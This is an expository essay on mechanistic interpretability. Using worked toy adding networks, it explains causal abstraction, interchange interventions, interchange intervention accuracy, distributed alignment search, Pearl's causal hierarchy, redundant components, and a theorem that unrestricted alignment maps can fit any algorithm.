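# What interchange interventions can and cannot identify about the algorithm inside a neural network

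## Neural networks as causal models, and how interchange interventions test an abstraction

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs are right, and nobody writes down how the trained network gets from input to output. Anyone who has the weights can follow every multiplication and addition. But a big network performs billions of these operations, and a person can't tell from a list of them whether the network is safe to use or what it will do on an unfamiliar input. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for a short, readable algorithm that correctly describes what happens inside the network.

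Different algorithms can give the same answers. Suppose a network adds three digits, $y = a + b + c$. Algorithm 1 first computes $S = a + b$ and then adds $c$. Algorithm 2 first computes $T = b + c$ and then adds $a$. The two agree on all thousand inputs, so outputs alone can't show which of them, if either, the network follows. Their outputs can differ only when someone changes the intermediate sum during the computation.

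Researchers can routinely intervene on the inside of a neural network, which is hard or impossible with a brain or an economy. They can stop the program, overwrite some of its activations (the values that its internal units take on for a given input) and let it continue. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) draws this contrast and concludes that claims about a network's structure can be put to the strictest experimental tests. Whether such tests can single out the right algorithm is a separate question, and stating it precisely requires a few definitions.

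### A network written as a causal model

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations that determine the values of some variables from the values of others. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) distinguish exogenous variables, which come from outside the model and have no equation, from endogenous variables, which each have one. An intervention, written $X \leftarrow x$, replaces the equation for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves the other equations unchanged. Solving the resulting equations gives what would happen if $X$ had the value $x$.

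A three-layer network fits this mould without any forcing. Let the input layer hold the digits $a, b, c$, let the middle ("hidden") layer have three units, and let the output be one number:

$$h_1 = a + b, \qquad h_2 = c, \qquad h_3 = b + c, \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

We call this network A. Its weights are the coefficients in these equations, and the output gives $h_3$ a weight of zero. Hidden units usually also apply a fixed nonlinear function to their sums, but addition does not need one. The input is the only exogenous variable. Network A has no noise terms, which causal models in medicine or economics use to represent unmeasured factors, so the input $(a, b, c)$ fully determines every other value.

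So the causal structure of a network is known completely from the start at the level of single units, but a single unit in a real network rarely means anything a person could name. Lorenz and Tull (2026) remark in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that any neural network is a causal model in a purely formal sense, and that whether its variables are interesting is a separate question.

### When an algorithm is an abstraction of a network

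The network is the low-level model $\mathcal{L}$, and the proposed algorithm is the high-level model $\mathcal{H}$. An abstraction map $\tau$ translates each state of the network (the full list of its activations) into values for the algorithm's variables. For network A and algorithm 1, the obvious $\tau$ takes $S$ from $h_1$ and $R$ from $h_2$, where $R = c$ is the stored copy of the third digit. It does not use $h_3$.

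Beckers and Halpern explain the test as two routes that ought to end in the same place. One route intervenes on the network, lets it run, and translates the final state upwards. The other translates the intervention first and then carries it out in the algorithm. $\mathcal{H}$ is a causal abstraction of $\mathcal{L}$ when the routes agree for every input $x$ and every intervention that has a translation:

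$$\tau\big(\mathcal{L}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

Mathematicians call this a commuting condition. For example, suppose network A is processing $(1, 2, 3)$ and we set $h_1$ to 9. The hidden layer becomes $(9, 3, 5)$ and the output becomes 12, which translates to $S = 9$, $R = 3$, $y = 12$. Setting $S$ to 9 in algorithm 1 on the same input gives the same values.

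The definition has to be fairly strict about what "translation" means. An earlier version, by Rubenstein and colleagues, let the modeller choose separately which low-level intervention corresponds to which high-level one. Beckers and Halpern show with examples that this freedom can hide important differences, so they derive the correspondence from $\tau$ instead. Their strictest notion, constructive abstraction, requires $\tau$ to divide the low-level variables into separate groups, each of which determines one high-level variable. Some low-level variables, like $h_3$, may not belong to any high-level variable. They expect this notion to be the most useful in practice.

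One example in the causal abstraction literature is an election. The low-level model has 99 voters, and the high-level model groups them into three blocs of 33 and keeps only the number of yes votes in each. *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates the rule that a low-level intervention counts as setting a high-level variable only if the states it leaves open translate into exactly the states that the high-level setting leaves open. Forcing voter 3 to vote yes leaves the bloc's total anywhere from 1 to 33, so it has no high-level counterpart, and the commuting condition does not constrain it. Forcing all 33 votes in the bloc does have a counterpart, because it fixes the total.

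Merging variables can also go wrong. Beckers and Halpern mention the case of replacing three variables with their sum, which is legitimate only if settings with the same sum always have the same downstream effects. When merging works, it can make the model much simpler. Geiger, Lu and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* that two groups of units can be connected even when the corresponding high-level variables are not, so a fully connected network may still have a sparse algorithm as its abstraction.

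### Swapping activations between two runs

Nobody can check the commuting condition for every value of $h_1$, because $h_1$ is a real number and could take infinitely many values. Most of those values also have no obvious translation. For example, if the network only ever adds digits, it is unclear what sum $h_1 = 0.37$ stands for.

The way round this, which Geiger, Richardson and Potts first tried in 2020 and Geiger and colleagues tied to Beckers and Halpern's theory in 2021, is to borrow values from the network itself. An interchange intervention involves two inputs. The network processes the base input, but at a chosen site $Z$, some set of activations, it receives the values that $Z$ takes on the source input:

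$$\mathcal{L}_{Z \leftarrow Z(\text{source})}(\text{base})$$

The translation then comes for free. Whatever activations the source input produces at $Z$ stand for whatever value the algorithm computes on the source input. (If two inputs produce the same activations at $Z$ while the algorithm assigns them different values, no consistent translation exists and the abstraction fails at that site.)

Take $(1, 2, 3)$ as the base and $(4, 5, 7)$ as the source. Without an intervention, the network outputs 6 for the base and 16 for the source. If the site holds $S$, the swap replaces its value with $4 + 5 = 9$, and the output should be $9 + 3 = 12$. If it holds $T$, the new value is $5 + 7 = 12$, and the output should be $1 + 12 = 13$. One run with the swap can therefore distinguish these hypotheses. Network A outputs 12 when $h_1$ is the site. An output of 6 would have meant that the site made no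 difference, and 16 would have meant that everything relevant to the answer passes through it.

Whether an interchange intervention can tell two algorithms apart depends on the choice of inputs. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with the same base but with $(4, 5, 6)$ as the source. On that pair, both algorithms predict 12, one from $9 + 3$ and the other from $1 + 11$. The predictions coincide whenever the first and third digits change by the same amount between base and source. That happens for 6.7% of all pairs, so a handful of random pairs would nearly always tell these two algorithms apart. Algorithms that differ only on rare inputs would be much harder to distinguish.

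The swap also shows why reading information out of a network is not enough to identify its algorithm. A common technique called probing trains a small classifier to recover some quantity from the activations. In network A, a probe would recover $T = b + c$ from $h_3$ with perfect accuracy. A researcher could wrongly conclude from this that the network uses algorithm 2, but swapping $h_3$ leaves the output at 6. Geiger and colleagues build a similar example in the 2021 paper, in which a unit encodes the sum of two inputs perfectly but has no effect on the output.

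Real networks seldom pass every test, so researchers report a proportion. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced the usual measure, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is the share of tested swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. For a set $D$ of base–source pairs $(b, s)$ and a high-level variable $S$,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbb{1}\Big[\, \mathcal{L}_{Z \leftarrow Z(s)}(b) \text{ and } \mathcal{H}_{S \leftarrow S(s)}(b) \text{ have the same output} \,\Big]$$

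where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. When base and source are always the same input, IIA is just ordinary accuracy at matching the algorithm's answers. Over all million pairs of inputs, algorithm 1 scores 100% at $h_1$ in network A. Algorithm 2 scores 6.7% there, and 6.7% again at $h_3$, the unit from which a probe reads $T$ without error.

IIA is an average, so it can be high even when the algorithm is always wrong on a small group of inputs. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) proposed a stricter score, the largest discrepancy over all the interventions, but most work on neural networks still uses the average.

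### Borrowed values and arbitrary values

An interchange intervention is an ordinary intervention. Lorenz and Tull write it as setting $Z$ to a constant, the value that the model computes for $Z$ on the source input. Swaps use only some of the constants one could choose, so an algorithm that passes every swap has passed a weaker test than constructive abstraction over arbitrary values.

A small change to network A shows the difference. Suppose the output is $\min(h_1, 18) + h_2$, which caps the first hidden unit's contribution at 18. The sum of two digits is never more than 18, so no input or swap triggers the cap, and algorithm 1 keeps its IIA of 100%. But if we set $h_1$ to 25 by hand while the network processes $(1, 2, 3)$, the network outputs 21. Algorithm 1 outputs 28 if $S$ is allowed to be 25.

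Whether algorithm 1 is an abstraction of the altered network depends on which values $\tau$ has to cover. Beckers and Halpern require a translation for every value that a group of variables could take. Geiger and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, allow $\tau$ to be undefined on values that no input produces. Under their definition, the behaviour at 25 is no counterexample, because 25 has no translation. This difference is why the 2021 paper can claim that passing all the swaps establishes a constructive abstraction, while Lorenz and Tull treat the swaps as the weaker condition. The looser definition seems good enough for describing what the network does with digits, but someone who wants to control the network by pushing $h_1$ to unusual values needs the stricter one.

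### Finding the site, and swaps in rotated coordinates

The discussion so far has assumed that the right site is known, but in practice researchers have to find it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) proposed a causal model, searched for sites that might match its variables, and tested each match with swaps. In its main task, a network had to judge the logical relation between two sentences with several quantifiers and negations. A version of the language model BERT reached 88% accuracy, against 46% for an older type of network. The swaps showed that BERT partly implemented the tree-shaped logic the researchers had used to generate the data, while the older network showed no such structure. The search was slow, taking 154 experiments (one for each combination of 14 high-level variables and 11 layers) at an average of 1.15 hours each, according to the paper's supplement.

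And it could only look at whole units or vectors of them. A Stanford AI Lab post on the method calls the number of possible matches astronomical even under that limit. Worse, the limit itself may be wrong, since a network can spread one quantity over many units and use each unit for several quantities. Here is a network, call it B, that does so on a small scale:

$$h_1 = 0.6\,S - 0.8\,c, \qquad h_2 = 0.8\,S + 0.6\,c, \qquad y = -0.2\,h_1 + 1.4\,h_2$$

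with $S = a + b$. The hidden layer contains $S$ and $c$ after a rotation, and the output weights undo the rotation, so $y$ is again $a + b + c$. On $(1, 2, 3)$ the hidden layer is $(-0.6,\ 4.2)$ and on $(4, 5, 7)$ it is $(-0.2,\ 11.4)$. Swapping $h_1$ gives an output of 5.92. Swapping $h_2$ gives 16.08. Neither is 12, and a researcher who tested unit by unit would conclude that network B has nothing to do with algorithm 1.

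The remedy is to rotate the hidden layer back before swapping. In the new coordinates $(S, c)$ the base has $(3, 3)$ and the source $(9, 7)$. Swap the first coordinate to get $(9, 3)$, rotate forward again to get $h = (3,\ 9)$, and the output is $-0.6 + 12.6 = 12$. This is a distributed interchange intervention. Writing $R$ for the change of coordinates, $P_S$ for the operation that keeps only the coordinates belonging to $S$, and $P_0$ for the one that keeps the others, it sets

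$$h \leftarrow R^{-1}\big(P_0\,R\,h(\text{base}) + P_S\,R\,h(\text{source})\big)$$

The alignment map $R$ is an invertible map that re-expresses a layer so that each high-level variable has its own block of coordinates. A distributed swap can set single units to values that they took in neither run. In network B, the units were at $-0.6$ and 4.2 on the base and at $-0.2$ and 11.4 on the source, and the swap set them to 3 and 9.

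Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, turned this into a search procedure, distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS starts from an arbitrary rotation $R_\theta$, performs swaps with it, and measures how far the network's outputs are from those the algorithm predicts:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(b,s)} \text{Loss}\Big(\mathcal{L}^{R_\theta}_{s}(b),\ \mathcal{H}_{S \leftarrow S(s)}(b)\Big)$$

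Here $\mathcal{L}^{R_\theta}_{s}(b)$ is the network's output on $b$ after a distributed swap from $s$. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to reduce the loss, while the network and the algorithm stay frozen. The researcher still picks the layer and the number of coordinates for each variable by hand. The definition doesn't require a rotation, and other invertible maps would work in principle. Researchers disagree about how flexible the map can be before a high score is no longer informative.

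Their test case was a network that receives four objects and must report whether the first two have the same relation, equal or unequal, as the last two. The natural algorithm computes whether each pair is equal and compares the results. In the first layer, DAS found a rotation with an IIA of 1.00 for this algorithm, while a search over groups of neighbouring units had reached only 0.60. A rival algorithm that stores the identity of the first object also solves the task perfectly, but its IIA under DAS never exceeded 0.55, where guessing would score 0.50. These figures are the best of three runs and were measured on the same input pairs used to fit the rotation, so they are somewhat inflated, but far too little to explain the gap between the two algorithms.

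### What it would mean to identify the algorithm

A question is identifiable when the available evidence leaves only one answer, or only answers that differ in ways that do not matter. Answers that fit the evidence equally well form an equivalence class. For single units of a network, identifiability is hardly an issue, since anyone with the weights can compute the result of any intervention. In Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, they can answer questions about observation, intervention and what would have happened in the same case. The open problem is identifying the high-level description, which means finding the right algorithm, where in the network it is realised, and the map that translates between the two.

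Every swap tests the algorithm, the site and the map together. When network B returned 5.92, the result counted against the combination of algorithm 1, the unit $h_1$ and a direct reading of $S$ from that unit. Neither algorithm 1 nor the choice of layer caused the failure. Geiger and colleagues work through a nearly identical case in the 2023 paper and call the negative result spurious. Because a failed swap counts only against a combination, ruling out an algorithm altogether would require a search over every site and every admissible map.

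Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. A network could store $-S$ and have the output subtract it, or store $2S$ and have the output halve it. Swaps give 12 in each case, and no one would call these different algorithms. The maps belong to one equivalence class, so we don't need to choose among them.

The ambiguity about the algorithm is more serious, and it already arises in the addition task. Suppose network C has a hidden layer that copies the input, $h = (a, b, c)$, and an output that adds the three units. Swapping $h_1$ and $h_2$ together gives $4 + 5 + 3 = 12$, as algorithm 1 predicts, and swapping $h_2$ and $h_3$ together gives $1 + 5 + 7 = 13$, as algorithm 2 predicts. Each algorithm passes at its own site on every pair of inputs, so by the definition both are constructive abstractions of the same network, even though the network never computes $a + b$ or $b + c$ as a separate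 quantity.

One more swap distinguishes network C from network A. Exchanging $h_1$ alone in network C gives $4 + 2 + 3 = 9$, so the site that supposedly held $S$ can be split into $a$ and $b$. Network A stores the sum as a single number, which can't be split this way. The 2023 paper ran this kind of check on its trained networks by looking for a second rotation inside the block that DAS had found. For the four-object task, the search for the first object's identity inside the representation of the left-hand equality scored 0.50 to 0.51, no better than guessing. That network seems to store whether two objects match without storing which objects they are.

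The result was different for a BERT model whose task was to decide whether one sentence implies another when a single word has changed, as from "taxi" to "car". DAS had found a block with an IIA of 1.00 for the variable "the first word implies the second". The second rotation split that block into two parts, one for each word's identity, with scores of 0.97 to 0.98. The block stored the two words rather than the logical relation between them, which could not be seen from the IIA of 1.00.

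## What exact re-runs settle that data from natural systems cannot

A doctor who treats a patient never learns how the same patient would have done without the treatment. Trials compare groups of patients, so they estimate the treatment's average effect rather than its effect on that patient. A researcher with a network's weights can measure the effect in a single case by running the same input again with one activation changed. A theorem shows that even unlimited observational data usually cannot settle every question about the effects of interventions, and that even unlimited experimental data usually cannot settle every question about what would have happened in an individual case.

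### Three levels of question

Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, define the three levels of Pearl's causal hierarchy (observation, intervention and what would have happened in the same case) with one piece of notation. Write $Y_x(u)$ for the value of $Y$ when the exogenous variables are $u$ and someone sets $X$ to $x$. The counterfactual level contains every joint probability of such values, for example

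$$P(Y_{x} = y,\ Y_{x'} = y')$$

which concerns a single case under two different settings of $X$. The interventional level keeps only the probabilities in which every term has the same setting. The observational level keeps those with no intervention at all.

Each level therefore includes the ones below it, so a complete answer at the top also settles the questions at the lower levels. The causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022, shows that a model that agrees with the truth at one level will almost never agree with it at the level above. "Almost never" means that exceptions exist, but a model drawn at random has probability zero of being one. Xia and Bareinboim extend the result to abstractions, showing that a high-level model that matches the translated behaviour of the low-level system at one level of the hierarchy will almost never match it at a higher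 one. They also show that matching at all three levels amounts to constructive abstraction, if we treat models with identical counterfactuals as the same. So data from the lower two levels of the hierarchy can't generally establish that an algorithm is an abstraction of a system.

Their example of the first step up is an invented study of a drug that comes in two doses. Wealthy patients tend to take both doses, and the drug helps only them. A wealthy patient who takes both recovers 90% of the time, and everyone else recovers 10% of the time. A simpler model has just two variables, full treatment and recovery. It reproduces every observed frequency of those two variables, including the 85% recovery rate among people who took both doses. It also predicts an 85% recovery rate if doctors made everybody take both, but the true rate would be 50%, because only half the population is wealthy.

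A randomised trial would have caught that mistake. But some mistakes get past every randomised trial. Let $X$ and $U$ be two independent fair coins, and compare two models of a third variable:

$$\text{copy model: } Y = U \qquad\qquad \text{XOR model: } Y = X \oplus U$$

The symbol $\oplus$ ("exclusive or") gives 1 when its two arguments differ and 0 when they match. Flipping $X$ always flips $Y$ in the XOR model but has no effect on $Y$ in the copy model.

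| | Copy model | XOR model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each observed pair $(X, Y)$ | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Probability that $Y = 1$ after setting $X$ to 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability that $Y = 1$ after setting $X$ to 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability that flipping $X$ in the same case changes $Y$ | 0 | 1 |

Suppose $X$ is a treatment and $Y = 1$ means the patient survives. The copy model describes a drug that has no effect, while the XOR model describes one that saves half the patients and kills the other half. Under either model, a trial with a million patients would find the same survival rate with and without treatment.

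One exact re-run separates the models. Suppose $X = 0$ and $U = 1$, so that both models give $Y = 1$. If we re-run this case with $X$ set to 1 and $U$ still at 1, the copy model gives 1 again, but the XOR model gives 0. Nobody can do this with patients, because $U$ stands for everything unrecorded about the patient and the moment. In a neural network, the input plays the role of $U$, and the researcher chooses it.

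If $X$ is an activation, the network computes it from the input, so ordinary runs on a given input show only one value of $X$. To see how the network behaves on the same input with a different value of $X$, the researcher has to overwrite the activation. An interchange intervention does this using the value $X$ takes on a source input.

### Four obstacles that disappear

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes the position of someone studying a network as almost the opposite of the usual one in causal analysis, with four of the typical obstacles absent.

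Researchers don't have to worry about hidden confounding in a neural network. In the drug study, wealth affected both treatment and recovery, so anyone who didn't record wealth would have overestimated the drug's effect. In a network, anything that influences both an activation and the output must be part of the input or an earlier activation, and researchers can inspect all of these. Overwriting the activation also stops these earlier values from influencing it.

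Researchers also don't have to guess the noise, meaning the unobserved conditions that affected the outcome. Pearl's method for computing counterfactuals is to infer those conditions from what happened (a step called abduction), make the change, and then work out the consequences with the conditions held fixed. For a network, abduction means looking up the input. Some networks, such as image generators, also use random numbers, which count as further exogenous variables, and researchers can store and reuse them.

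Samples also come in pairs, because the network and the algorithm can process the same input. A neuroscientist, by contrast, may have recordings of small brain regions from some people and of whole lobes from others, with nothing linking the two sets. Finally, researchers can set any activation to any value, so no intervention is forbidden or impossible.

Methods that learn abstraction maps from sampled data have to replace these advantages with assumptions. According to *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues, 2025), some earlier methods needed complete causal models at both levels or known causal graphs, while others needed linear equations, paired samples or data from interventions. Theasumption in the paper's own method is meant to be weaker. It requires only partial knowledge of which low-level variables belong to which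 high-level one, such as which brain regions lie in which lobe. The method looks for a map that turns the low-level distribution into the high-level one.

The correct map passes that test, but so do others. In the case they solve, the map is linear and the data follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions centred on zero, so reversing every sign in a perfect map gives another that passes equally well. The reversed map would translate unusually high activity as unusually low. Recording a single brain at both levels at the same moment would rule it out, and every run of a network provides this kind of simultaneous recording.

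Massidda, Magliacane and Bacciu (2024), in *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models*, learn the map and the causal models at both levels. They assume that all the equations are linear, that there are no hidden common causes, that causal paths never cancel and that the noise is not Gaussian. They need the last assumption because, with Gaussian noise, a linear model in which $X$ causes $Y$ can produce exactly the same data as one in which $Y$ causes $X$. Other noise distributions make the two directions distinguishable. They also need a small dataset that records both levels together, from which they estimate the map. Computing what a given network does after a given change requires none of these assumptions.

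### Is patching counterfactual evidence?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, place swapping activations between runs, often called patching, on the second level of the hierarchy. In their view, it supports claims about the average effect of an edit over a set of prompts, while counterfactual claims about networks remain "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". If they are right, exact re-runs lack much of the advantage described so far.

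Joshi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They ask whether it would have answered "Rome" if its fifth layer had held the activations that it produces for "The Colosseum is in". They argue that patching carries out only the middle step of Pearl's recipe, because it makes the change but lacks the structural model that abduction and prediction require. They also ask what in the model's internal state, beyond the recorded activations, led to "Paris".

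In an ordinary forward pass, only the prompt and the program that computes the output from it determine the result. That program is the structural model, so running it again on the same prompt with the fifth layer changed holds fixed everything that must be held fixed and gives the counterfactual answer for that prompt. Joshi and colleagues come close to accepting this elsewhere in the same paper. Their guide for classifying methods puts patching on the third level when the question concerns one particular prompt, and they list as an open question when patching coincides with counterfactual reasoning in language models.

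Joshi and colleagues have a better case against the way researchers often report patching. Suppose researchers flipped $X$ in a thousand runs of the coin models and published only how often $Y$ was 1 before and after. Both figures would be about 50% for both models, so the report would lose what the exact re-runs had shown. Counting the runs in which $Y$ changed gives 0% for one model and 100% for the other. They object that interchange interventions also test only a regularity across many pairs of inputs. But IIA compares each output with the prediction for that pair before averaging, so it is informative in the same way as counting the runs in which $Y$ changed.

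The objection is also right about concepts. One run settles the claim "Had layer 5 held these numbers, the output would have been Rome", because it is about activations. "Had the model placed the tower in Rome, it would have answered Rome" is a claim about a concept. To test it, someone first has to say which part of the activations represents location and which values of that part stand for Rome, and full access to the activations doesn't supply that. The activations from the Colosseum prompt differ in many ways besides location, since that prompt is about an amphitheatre instead of a tower. Likewise, swapping $h_1$ in the first section's network B gave 5.92, which is the exact answer to a question about $h_1$ but not to any question about the sum $S$.

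A survey in the same paper suggests how often researchers skip this step when they word their claims. Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compared the level of evidence each method provides with the level the wording implies. Of the 185 claims they could score, 99 (53.5%) were worded more strongly than the method supports. The gap was one level for 76 claims and two levels for 23. A typical one-level gap was a patching result reported as what a model "encodes" or as "the circuit" for a task. Two-level gaps mostly came from describing what a probe can read as something the model "encodes".

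The figure is rough. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 did the first round of scoring under human oversight, and then seven language models, including Opus, scored the same claims independently. Their agreement on the strength of the wording was moderate, at 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scheme also ignores hedges, so "may encode" counts the same as "encodes". If phrases like "the circuit" are treated as mere naming habits, the share falls to 47%. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured how readers could take the wording, and that a gap doesn't make the finding wrong.

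Most of the one-level gaps are between evidence from patching or similar interventions and claims that use words like "encodes". Reclassifying patching as third-level evidence would close many of these gaps on paper, but it would not make the claims any better supported. A claim that a model encodes sentiment is about a concept, and it lacks a tested abstraction to support it.

### Causes that a single change does not reveal

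Even for plain activations, an exact answer can mislead. Let network D be an adding network with a spare copy of the sum:

$$h_1 = a + b, \qquad h_2 = a + b, \qquad h_3 = c, \qquad y = \max(h_1, h_2) + h_3$$

With $(4, 5, 7)$ as the base and $(1, 2, 3)$ as the source, swapping only $h_1$ leaves the output at 16, because $h_2$ still holds 9. If $h_1$ alone held $S$, the swap would give $3 + 7 = 10$. Swapping only $h_2$ also leaves the output at 16. A researcher who tested the units one at a time on this pair would conclude that neither matters, but swapping both gives 10.

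*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) discusses this problem, which philosophers call overdetermination. One proposed remedy is to suppress a component when it is active and also activate it when it is not. That works for network D. With $(1, 2, 3)$ as the base and $(4, 5, 7)$ as the source, swapping either copy gives $9 + 3 = 12$, as algorithm 1 predicts. Over all pairs of inputs, algorithm 1 has an IIA of 53% at $h_1$ and 100% at the two copies together.

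This remedy fails when there is a third copy. Suppose the output uses the median of three copies of $S$. Changing one copy in either direction never changes the median, so the IIA at any single copy drops to 6.7%, the same as the wrong algorithm scored in network A. The IIA at any two copies together is 100%.

It isn't clear how often large models are built like this. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated complete overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of redundant components usually add up, and when they do, removing one still makes a measurable difference.

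Backups that start working only when something else fails are better documented. McGrath and colleagues give a two-line model of one. Let $x = u$ and $y = x + f$, where $f$ is 0 when $x$ equals $u$ and $u$ otherwise. In a normal run, all of $y$ comes from $x$. Setting $x$ to 0 changes $f$ to $u$, so $y$ stays the same.

McGrath and colleagues found similar backup behavior in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played. Language models of this type alternate between attention layers, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. The researchers replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the model's preferred next word. Often a later attention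 layer contributed more than before, and some late MLP layers that normally lower the score lowered it less. For changes in the middle of the network, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the loss, so the final output reflected less than a third of what the replaced layer normally contributes. Earlier researchers had suspected that such backups come from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, but this model was trained without it.

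With exact access, a researcher can change one layer while holding all the others at their original values, which prevents any backup from responding. The result is called the direct effect. It combines the changed layer with values the other layers had in the same case without the change, so it belongs to the third level of the hierarchy, and experiments on natural systems generally can't measure it.

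Later layers also undo earlier work when nobody has intervened. In the transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer adds its output to a running total that all later layers read. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add. In five of seven families of openly available models, including Llama 3 and Gemma but not GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi, a layer's addition tended to point partly in the opposite direction from the one before it. When the researchers scaled up one layer's addition, the next layer's opposing addition grew roughly in proportion. When they removed the addition, the next layer often added some of it back. They caution that removal puts the model in a state it never normally reaches, and that this compensation may have a separate cause.

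Patrawala and colleagues found that the next layer opposes only some of the main directions in which a layer writes. It cancels one group almost completely and strengthens another. The cancellation is close to the kind that Massidda and colleagues had to assume does not occur. When a swap changes one layer's output, the next layer may remove most of the change, so a weak effect at the end is little evidence of what the first layer computed.

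The only complete test for redundancy is to change components together, in every combination. McGrath and colleagues' model has 32 layers. The attention parts alone give 496 pairs, 4,960 triples and more than four billion combinations in total, each of which would need testing on many inputs. Individual units have far too many combinations to test. Swapping a whole layer at once takes few runs and replaces every copy stored there, but a successful swap shows only that the information was somewhere in the layer.

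Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise. It finds the component with the largest effect, keeps that one changed, and looks for the next. This should find many backups, because their effects appear once the main component is disabled. It would fail on the network with three copies and a median, where no single change has any effect, so the search cannot choose a first component.

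## A proof that unrestricted maps fit any algorithm, and its test on untrained networks

A swap tests an algorithm only through an alignment map, so the result depends on which maps researchers allow. DAS allows only rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if every invertible map is allowed, then under five assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. In that case, passing every swap shows only that the network gets the right answers, which researchers already knew.

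### What the theorem assumes

The possible inputs must be countable, meaning that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts qualify because they are finite strings of symbols from a finite alphabet, and digital images qualify too.

No layer may lose information about the input, so two different inputs must always produce different activations. This sounds demanding, since many networks set negative activations to zero and could send two inputs to the same place. But Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights satisfy it with probability one. Two given inputs can collide only if a randomly drawn weight equals one exact number. That has probability zero, and countably many such coincidences still have probability zero together. (The proof treats weights as real numbers with unlimited precision.)

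Every output must be reachable from every layer, meaning that some setting of the layer's activations makes the network produce that output. A language model can violate this condition in theory, because its final layer may be too narrow to make every word in the vocabulary the top choice, but this seems to be rare in practice.

The network must also have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare unit in each layer. Finally, it must solve the task on every input. None of the five assumptions concerns how the network computes its answers.

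### Building a map for the wrong algorithm

Network A from the first section satisfies all of this. It computes $h_1 = a + b$, $h_2 = c$ and $h_3 = b + c$, and outputs $h_1 + h_2$. Consider an algorithm that it plainly doesn't use. Algorithm 3 finds the larger of the first two digits, $M = \max(a, b)$, and then adds the smaller one and the third digit:

$$y = M + \min(a, b) + c$$

This gives the right sum on all thousand inputs. With $(1, 2, 3)$ as the base and $(4, 5, 7)$ as the source, replacing $M$ should give $5 + 1 + 3 = 9$. Swapping $h_1$ gives 12, and over all pairs of inputs, algorithm 3 has an IIA of 13.3% at $h_1$. Everything in network A is a weighted sum of the digits, so the effect of a linear swap is also a weighted sum. No linear map can raise the IIA to 100%, because the larger of two digits is not a weighted sum of them.

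An unrestricted map can do it. We number each input by writing its digits together, so that $(1, 2, 3)$ becomes 123. The map can compute this number from the hidden layer, since $b = h_3 - h_2$ and $a = h_1 - b$. For this input, it re-expresses the hidden layer as $(123, 123, 123)$, where the first coordinate is the block for $M$. The block determines the variable because $M = 2$ can be worked out from 123.

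The swap then produces $(457, 123, 123)$. No input gives this combination, but it identifies both the source and the base, so it also determines the output that algorithm 3 predicts, which is 9. What remains is to decide which activations in the real network $(457, 123, 123)$ stands for, and here the person building the map has a free choice. Any vector will do if network A outputs 9 for it and nothing else has used it yet. Write $m$ for the source's number, $n$ for the base's number and $y^*$ for the predicted output. One formula then covers all 999,000 pairs of different inputs:

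$$(m,\ n,\ n) \;\longmapsto\; h = (y^* + 0.5,\ \ -0.5,\ \ 1000m + n)$$

In the example, $h = (9.5,\ -0.5,\ 457123)$ and the network outputs 9. No input makes $h_2$ negative, so vectors like this one never coincide with natural ones, and the third entry distinguishes them from each other. The map can be defined arbitrarily on the rest of the space, since no test uses it. Algorithm 3 now has an IIA of 100% over all million pairs.

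This is easy in Network A because $h_3$ has no effect on the output. Most networks have no such unit, so the general proof uses continuity instead. If a vector gives one answer a strictly higher score than every other, all vectors close enough to it produce the same answer. There are uncountably many such vectors, but countably many inputs can lead to only countably many swapped states, so an unused vector with the right output is always available.

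With several layers, the proof works forward from the input one layer at a time and maintains three conditions:

- Each variable's own coordinate determines its value.
- The coordinates that no swap touches still carry the values of earlier variables, which is why every layer needs a spare unit.
- The network's final output matches the algorithm's after any swaps made so far.

Since no layer loses information, the next layer still carries whatever a swap changed, and the builder has the same free choice there.

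### Why exact re-runs do not block it

All million outputs in the example are exactly what the network would produce, with no hidden confounder or unknown noise. Network A does output 9 at $(9.5,\ -0.5,\ 457123)$. But the claim that moving to this vector amounts to replacing $M$ is arbitrary, and no further run of the network can refute it.

Full access even helps the builder of the map, who has to know what the network outputs for a vector before choosing that vector. Sutter and colleagues call the map in their proof a form of extreme overfitting, because it relies on perfect information about both the swapped states and the network. In the example, the map is essentially a 999,000-entry table of algorithm 3's answers. Requiring the map to be smooth would not rule out such a table, because in three dimensions a smooth invertible map can send any finite list of points to any other list of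 the same length.

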